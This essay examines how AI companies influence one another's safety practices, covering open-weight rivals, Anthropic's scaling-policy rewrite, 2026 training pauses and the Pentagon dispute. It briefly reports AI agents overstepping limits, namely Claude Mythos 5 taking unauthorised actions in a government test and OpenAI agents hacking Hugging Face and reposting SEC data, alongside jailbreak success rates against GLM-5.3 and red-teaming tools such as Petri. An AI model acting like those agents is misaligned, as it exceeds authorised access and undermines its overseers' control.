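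That passes the first two checks for influence, in this case the leader's influence on the open-weight challenger. It is doubtful that the delay cost Z.ai much, because, as MindStudio pointed out, the company could sell access during those weeks while nobody could yet run the model for free. Politics is another possible cause. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Trump administration seemed to be looking for ways to regulate open models.

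The delay also did little to make the released model safe. Simple techniques that did not work on Claude got Fasano and colleagues past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI reached a similar view of open-weight models in general. A developer can't monitor or ban users once they run the model on their own machines. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used GLM-5.3.

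Leading open-weight developers publish technical reports and model cards, but most devote far more space to capability than to danger. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 included attempts to make the model misbehave and compared it with other open models. DeepSeek added safety tests during *Nature*'s peer review of its R1 paper. Meta and OpenAI have published more than either, including tests of whether their open-weight models help with serious attacks.

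Outsiders have supplied much of the useful evidence about the most capable Chinese models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but seemed to resist manipulation better than those of other Chinese models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

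American policy may have widened the difference. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that the government's voluntary review of new models appeared to leave out open-weight ones. If so, developers that publish their weights would face less scrutiny than those that keep control of their models, though some open-weight companies feared customers would prefer models with official approval.

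Open-weight competition has helped lower the leading companies' prices. It also made OpenAI somewhat more open for a while, in areas where the company had little to lose. In the clearest case of copying on safeguards, Z.ai copied Anthropic.

### Publicly funded and non-profit developers

DeepSeek and Z.ai are businesses, but a few governments and charities also train models, and some of these groups are more open than any commercial developer. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided enough to count as open source.

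Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Mozilla credits the consortium with publishing the model's weights, data and training code. The developers also excluded text from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even when the owners objected after the text had been collected. Apertus showed that a developer could train a large model under that rule.

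The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), around a sixteenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It was a serious model, but few customers of OpenAI or Anthropic would consider switching to it. The comparison between pharmacies in Chile and milk in Mexico suggests that an incumbent has little to fear from such a rival.

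Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes the OLMo models with their data and code. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years. Anthropic took in more than that every day in the third quarter of 2026. Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million. It aims to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that could check the actions of other companies' agents.

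No leading company is known to have changed a practice because of Apertus, OLMo or LawZero. The closest example is a training technique Ai2 described in 2024, which rewards models for answers that a computer can verify. Ai2's name for it, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, became standard in the industry. But OpenAI had already released o1, and the technique makes models more capable, not safer. Such influence is hard to detect, because an engineer at a large company can read Ai2's code without telling anyone. LawZero is also young, and its product would be useful to rivals only if it worked.

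Supporters of a public option want governments to compete on a larger scale. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University have argued that the United States should build its own computing centres and models rather than rely on a few companies. SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute but left funding to later budgets. The European Union has proposed spending €20 billion on very large computing centres, mostly for companies and researchers to use. None of these efforts has yet produced a public supplier that could take customers from the leading companies.

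A small public model could still serve as a benchmark for a rule, as Uruguay's pension fund did. Regulators who want developers to respect website owners' objections can point to Apertus when companies say doing so is impossible. But regulators would still have to write the rule, and companies could reply that a frontier model needs more data.

### Open safety tools

Publicly funded work has had more success with tools than with models. In May 2024, AISI released Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models. Researchers use it to specify the tasks, the tools the model may use and the scoring method, and can then run the same test on models from many companies. Organisations don't each have to build their own system, and they can more easily repeat one another's results.

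Leading companies use Inspect. Google DeepMind has published tests that run on Inspect and check whether models can act stealthily. Anthropic built Petri, which it released in October 2025, on top of Inspect. In Petri, one AI model converses with another to try to provoke bad behaviour, and a third scores the transcripts. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models, including competitors' models, and AISI used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

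It is less clear whether Anthropic's rivals rely on Petri for their own decisions. Anyone can run Petri on the rivals' models without permission, so it has made models easier to compare even if the rivals don't use it themselves. But a company that dislikes the results can object that a competitor wrote the test, which is harder to say about Inspect.

Rivals have readily used Anthropic's code when it improved their products. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it four months later, and Google soon followed. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3's capability tests inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The protocol spread for much the same reasons as Signal's encryption. It was free, worked well and made the adopter's product more useful. Petri is also free, but running it may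 give a company a reason to delay a launch.

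## Costly restraint and how rivals responded

Delay puts an AI company at a greater disadvantage than most other safety practices, because its competitors can use the time to catch up. In its first safety framework, Anthropic seemed to promise that it would delay whenever safety required it, even if nobody else did. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, but nine months later it delayed the training of its next model anyway. Rivals could therefore follow its example either by withdrawing a commitment or by delaying their own training.

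### The promise to pause and its escape clause

The original RSP specified the safeguards required at each level of capability. If Anthropic's models were about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready, the company would stop training and releasing them until those safeguards were ready.

Williams and Freund, who write for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Many people still believed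 the promise was binding, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

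OpenAI added its clause six months after Anthropic widened its own, but this is weak evidence that it was imitating Anthropic. Any company that expects to face a careless competitor would want such a clause and would give up nothing by adding it.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of the RSP, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table simplifies the plans in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a light revision from April.

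| What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current filters, testing and security, or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend the same protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably including security against theft by states |
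| Sabotage a company that relies on it heavily | Report the AI's capabilities and behaviour, and how Anthropic monitors it | A strong argument that the AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish reports for outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious employees and the AI itself |

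Anthropic had presented some of the measures in the right-hand column as its own commitments. It now says it will "strive to advance" them but can't promise to follow them alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. They say it now starts from weaker future safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

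In Granovetter's threshold model, Anthropic's stated threshold for the most expensive safeguards used to be about 0, meaning it would adopt them before anyone else had. Now it waits for all its serious competitors to adopt them, unless it is clearly ahead. In the example of six companies with thresholds from 0 to 5, raising Alder's threshold from 0 to 5 leaves nobody to go first, so none of the six adopts the practice. The loss is smaller if Alder would never have kept its promise, which is roughly how Karnofsky defends Anthropic's change.

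Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors' conduct. Under one, if it alone has a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise will rarely apply. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's November essay in which he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

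Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety, and to delay if it has to. The promise holds only if every competitor with such a model can make that argument, so a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from it.

Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and could be adopted at similar or lower cost. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top and encourage other companies to promise the same. If several did, a good filter or monitoring system could spread without anyone shaming the companies that lacked it. But Anthropic says it would not necessarily delay a model to catch up, so the promise works best for low-cost improvements, which companies already had the least reason to resist.

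Anthropic also committed to two new kinds of document. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explaining why it has decided to proceed. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it lists public but non-binding goals and reports whether it met them.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year. He argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of its models. If staff concluded that a model had crossed the next threshold, the company might have to pause, so they were under great pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he says he felt the pressure.

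Karnofsky also thinks the company could not have met the next set of requirements in time. People generally understood them to include protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. He sees no way to do that within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

Karnofsky doubts that a pause would alarm the world into acting, though he thinks one that did might be worthwhile. His reason is that a company may stop being able to show that a risk is low long before it can show that the risk is high. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models would not help people make weapons. More than nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company that paused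 in this situation would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a pause could be right in future circumstances but does not want to commit to one in advance.

Karnofsky denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a trustworthy agreement to pause would leave every company better off. He says that some companies just behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. That alone doesn't prove his point, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains by exploiting a careful rival. He needs the stronger claim that these companies would refuse even a pause that everyone joined. He doesn't name them, so outsiders can't easily check this.

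An analysis in Lawfare takes the opposite view. It argues that no company paused when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023 because none could be confident that the others would follow. It concludes that an effective pause has to be collective and verifiable. If that is right, better verification could make a pause possible, but if Karnofsky is right about the companies behind the leaders, verification would mostly confirm that they were still racing. Anthropic's own policy, which cites "a collective action problem" as the cause, sounds closer to Lawfare than to Karnofsky.

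Karnofsky has also revised his view of how a race to the top works. He used to picture companies competing over the text of their policies. He now expects several companies to adopt similar policies, committed employees at some of them to do good work under those policies, and the other companies to match whatever outsiders can see of that work. His new view better fits how safety frameworks have spread, but it implies that practices outsiders can't see will spread poorly.

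### GovAI's criticisms

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy but later approved of it with reservations. Their main objection is that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have caused a scandal, but they expect much less reaction if Anthropic publicly reports that the risk is unacceptable and justifies the release anyway.

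They also argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation. It could have promised more on its own too, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval for releases above a certain capability. And Anthropic still mostly marks its own homework. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and omits important information. (METR has since reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports.)

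On balance, Williams and Freund think honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. They think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports help make up for the lost promise, and they note that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

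### Did rivals copy the retreat?

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat the new RSP as an excuse to promise less. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. But much of the industry's retreat came before Anthropic's decision. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, Meta's promise had been narrow from the start, and xAI removed its specific thresholds in August 2025. Anthropic's decision probably made further retreats easier to defend, but no rival is known to have cited it as a reason.

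It is also hard to find a rival that has adopted Risk Reports. Williams and Freund note that California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice require developers to give officials broadly similar information. A company can therefore do much of the work of a Risk Report without publishing anything comparable. This is a problem for Karnofsky's theory, because he expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and press the worst companies to improve.

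### Restraint in 2026

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026. It gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when stronger safeguards were ready and it released a Mythos-class model to the public. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Constantin reported. Outsiders can confirm the release dates, but only Anthropic knows how early it could have released the model while meeting its own safety standards.

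Axios (2026) reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic and OpenAI both release some models to selected partners first. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI, but the US government certainly did. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

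OpenAI disclosed a pause in training before Anthropic did. It had stopped some training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents hacked into Hugging Face. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused training unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. Axios also reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

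OpenAI paused training again in late September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company's agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

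All three pauses followed incidents at the company that paused, so the incidents explain them better than imitation does. Pausing after an incident is also easier to justify to investors, because carrying on could bring lawsuits or government intervention.

Anthropic's decision in November is therefore a better test. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to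 January*).

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, to keep AI from speeding up its own development too quickly.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to prove that its safeguards worked before it passed each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never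 build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

In June, the same week that Anthropic said the world should have the option of a pause, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules rather than "private companies acting alone", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By November, OpenAI wanted the companies to agree on limits among themselves. However, its proposal commits it to nothing until others agree, whereas Anthropic had already postponed a training run.

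| Measure | Who moved first | Who had followed by early December 2026 | Another likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited early release of a model skilled at hacking | Anthropic, February to June | OpenAI for some models, Z.ai for two weeks | US government restrictions |
| Pause in training after an incident | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic in the summer, then OpenAI again in September | The companies' own incidents |
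| Call for the industry to slow down | Anthropic, 12 September | The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, the same day | General alarm after the summer |
| Data on how well models predict text, offered as a basis for limits | OpenAI, 22 November | Anthropic, 4 December | None obvious |
| Delay in training without an incident | Anthropic, announced 30 November | No known match | – |
| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic, announced 30 November | No known match | – |

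Rivals quickly followed Anthropic on measures that required only statements or data from them. Nobody is known to have followed it on the two measures that most directly slow a company down. But this record covers only the five days after the announcement, and a company can postpone a training run without telling anyone, so it is too early to call the example a failure.

### How much time the delays buy

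The six-week delay, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in such a close race, probably postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the model that starts training in January can use methods that were not ready in November.

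These estimates can both be right. Customers may get the next Claude model six weeks late, while the research behind later models hardly slows.

The AI Futures Project expects more from the waiting periods, if companies keep them in place the entire time AI is taking over its own development.

| Wait before a new model may assist AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
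|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the longer wait would add only about a third of a year, less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped in September pacing might provide.

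These figures all depend on one family of models with very uncertain inputs, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A simpler calculation also gives a modest result. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

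The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than Amodei suggests. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not obviously punish the company. If that holds, rivals preparing to sell shares have less reason to fear copying the delay.

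### The charge that Anthropic speeds up the race

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that Anthropic has made the race considerably faster. If so, even a six-week delay could offset only a small part of that speedup. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, led a team that built its internal research infrastructure, and left about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November.

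He describes three ways Anthropic accelerated AI. It advanced the frontier itself. It helped Chinese developers, who can train their models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. And it pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.

In his account, Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Each step was easier to justify because staff believed Anthropic would use the technology better than its competitors would.

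Zarkesh's second charge, that Anthropic has obstructed cooperation, follows from the same belief. The company's case for pushing ahead depends on not trusting others to lead, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, especially of Altman and OpenAI. He also says its "dogmatic and hawkish views" have hampered cooperation with China. He worries that Anthropic will find reasonable objections to almost any agreement that would make it lose its position, and that even its staff will struggle to tell those objections from self-interest.

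Zarkesh credits Anthropic with important precedents for safety and transparency, and he calls the embedded evaluators and the delayed training run meaningful sacrifices. This praise makes his testimony more credible than a blanket condemnation would be, although he offers no measurements of how much Anthropic sped up its rivals.

Other critics have made parts of the same case. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Zarkesh, by contrast, thinks that competitors now share many of Anthropic's concerns and that Anthropic should trust them more. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and better safety, and that it draws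 its rivals into both races. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off because Amodei admits that a company can still influence others from second place.

Amodei partly accepts the charge that Anthropic has sped up AI development, but replies that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that its record justifies the strategy overall. He thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

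Amodei's plan includes coordinating with China on safety, and he applauded the incident hotline the American and Chinese governments set up, but he also wants strict controls on exports to China. Lifland thinks Amodei gives international agreement far too small a role, because the American lead is much shorter than the years of slowdown Lifland believes are necessary.

### What evidence could decide between them

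The sacrifices Amodei lists don't rebut the charge that Anthropic has accelerated AI development, because a company could make all of them and still speed up its rivals if they respond more to its products than to its precautions. The best evidence would be internal planning documents from OpenAI and Google, which might show whether executives moved staff and computing power into automated AI research because of Anthropic's progress or had already decided to do so. Court cases sometimes make such documents public.

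Anthropic's own delay is also a small natural experiment. If its progress has been driving its rivals, some of them should slow down a little when it does. If they do so without improving their safeguards, that would support Zarkesh's account of competitive pressure. If they also announce similar work on alignment and security, that would support Amodei's claim about setting an example. If they carry on as before, Anthropic is probably less influential than either man believes. But companies plan training runs months ahead, and rivals know this delay is due to end in January, so a lack of response would be only weak evidence.

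Researchers could examine distillation more directly by comparing how quickly Chinese developers caught up with Anthropic's models during periods of restricted and general release. They would have to account for everything else those developers were doing at the time, but a consistent difference would show how much Anthropic's public products help its competitors.

The charge of obstruction has already been partly tested. Zarkesh praised OpenAI's publication of its text-prediction data as an olive branch, made with no assurance that competitors would respond. Eight days after his letter, Anthropic published its own data and offered to collaborate, which counts against him. But in the same article it objected to using that data as the basis for limits, as he had predicted. The objections may well be correct, and Zarkesh himself calls the measure a very rough indicator of harm. However, a company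 protecting its lead would have written much the same thing as a sincere sceptic.

A clearer test would be whether Anthropic signs an agreement that it considers adequate for safety but expects would lose it first place. If it signed, Zarkesh's charge would look much weaker. If it kept rejecting workable limits that its main rivals had accepted, without proposing others that would bind it as tightly, the charge would look right.

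## Staff, recruits and customers as sources of pressure

Zarkesh's letter is one former employee's account of how Anthropic affects its rivals. Employees may also spread that influence, because they know how a company really works and can take their skills to another. Amodei considers this one of the main ways Anthropic's practices reach its competitors.

### What recruits tell the companies they turn down

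Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks those recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei knows what he asks recruits to say, but he has much less insight into why a rival's executives later took an interest. He also benefits if people believe his explanation. He names no practice, company or date, so outsiders can't check any case. His request also makes the recruits' message less informative, because if Anthropic asks everyone to give the same reason, a rival will hear it even from people who joined for the salary or the shares.

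The mechanism is still plausible for cheap practices. Suppose Birch would gain $2 million a year from each researcher it now loses to Alder. If matching Alder's outside testing costs Birch $10 million a year, Birch breaks even by winning back five researchers. If the practice is a delay that costs $1 billion in sales, Birch would have to win back 500.

Some independent evidence suggests that rivals were at risk of losing staff to Anthropic. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. But career records don't include people's reasons for moving, and Anthropic was also growing very fast.

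Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers for a study published in 2021. Most wanted safety research to have higher priority, and they overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. Opinion surveys help only a little in judging pressure from staff, because these answers don't show how many researchers would turn down a better-paid job over either issue.

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on the control of future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI announced a new safety committee of its board 11 days after his criticism, but it also broke up his team. It evidently wanted to answer the complaint, though not in the way Leike had wanted.

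### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The early 2026 dispute over military AI is a better test because there is public evidence about several companies' staff, customers and contracts. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 to develop prototypes for the Pentagon. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the contract documents, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit.

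The companies then negotiated terms for the military's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The surveillance exception matters because much surveillance is legal. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and use AI to assemble a detailed picture of someone's life.

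When the talks failed in late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before. President Trump banned the use of Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

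Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in San Francisco blocked both bans, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely.

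Anthropic says that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A company in court has a reason to give a high figure, but the other lost business was certainly worth more than the original $200 million contract, which is roughly what Anthropic took in each day in the third quarter of 2026. Its rivals gained the military work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other models.

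### The staff of Google and OpenAI

During the standoff, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to keep refusing the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for Google to adopt the same limits as Anthropic.

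In a passage quoted by the blogger Reece, the open letter's signatories accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If all four companies had refused, the Pentagon would have had no leading American model for its classified networks and would probably have had to bargain. Once one company accepted, any company that still refused would lose business while depriving the military of little.

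OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the government designated Anthropic (Kahn, 2026). Google confirmed its deal in late April, a day after more than 580 employees asked its chief executive to refuse, according to The Next Web. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026) lists seven companies with classified Pentagon deals as of 1 May, not including Anthropic.

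Google's staff once had more influence. In 2018 their protests led the company to give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and to publish a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google removed the pledge in February 2025. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have since weakened the staff's position, and that Google closed many of the internal mailing lists people had used to organise. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he spent two months trying to prevent the 2026 deal.

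The 2018 protest changed Google's conduct for several years, but it didn't keep AI out of Maven. Other suppliers took over, and by early 2026 the military was running Claude on the system that grew out of the project.

### What the rivals signed

OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The details of Google's deal come from The Next Web and from the legal experts Nolan interviewed.

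| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI signed | What Google signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Lawful purposes, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | A ban on mass surveillance | A ban on deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" | A statement that the models should not be used for mass surveillance |
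| Autonomous weapons | A ban on fully autonomous weapons | A ban where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control | A statement that the models should not be used for weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Technical safeguards | Guardrails against both uses stay in place | OpenAI says it keeps full control | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

OpenAI added the ban on deliberate surveillance on 2 March, three days after signing the deal. By then customers were boycotting ChatGPT and some OpenAI staff were objecting. Altman later apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". The new clause covers the use of data bought from brokers, which the phrase "all lawful purposes" would otherwise have allowed.

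Anthropic's refusal probably made OpenAI's terms stricter, since OpenAI acted later and the change dealt with one of Anthropic's two exceptions. Customers and staff learned largely from that refusal that a company could say no, so the backlash isn't really a separate explanation. But OpenAI gave up little, because it kept the contract and the weapons clause still mostly restates existing rules. OpenAI argues that its terms protect the public better than Anthropic's earlier contract did, since it runs the models on its own cloud and has its own staff involved. Outsiders can't verify this without the full text, and The Intercept received the contract's oversight section with every word blacked out.

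The refusal doesn't seem to have improved Google's terms. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same conditions to every company, yet two months later Google accepted weaker ones. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google's deal lacked even the contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI's had. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues hadn't heard about the deal. Public attention had moved on, and Google could now point to what happened to Anthropic to argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks.

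### Did customers reward the refusal?

On 28 February, the day after OpenAI signed, US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to Sensor Tower (2026). Claude also overtook ChatGPT in US downloads. A rise that large can still involve a small share of users. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, a 295% increase means about four in 1,000 do.

Businesses moved towards Anthropic more slowly but in larger numbers. Ramp, a company that processes business spending, tracks how many of its American customers pay each AI developer. OpenAI led Anthropic by 21.5 percentage points in October 2025, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and by 11 points in February and 4.6 in March, according to its *What drives AI adoption?*. In April, Anthropic moved ahead, with 34.4% of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3%, as Axios reported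 in *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

Anthropic was gaining about 2.6 points a month on OpenAI before the dispute and about 6.5 points a month after it. This fits the idea that businesses rewarded the refusal but doesn't prove it. Anthropic was already growing fast, and it quadrupled its share of Ramp's customers within a year, according to VentureBeat (2026). The dispute also gave the company weeks of free publicity. Ramp concluded only that businesses had disregarded the government's threat.

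Executives at rival companies would have seen a company defy the Pentagon and keep growing. They would also have seen the lawsuits and the lost government work, and seven companies decided to sign.

### A letter signed across companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories a day later, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. xAI's staff were absent from the list.

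In an early tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn figures for company size. Senior people signed at a much higher rate than others. Many employees may never have seen the letter before it came out, so the low percentages don't mean that everyone else disagreed.

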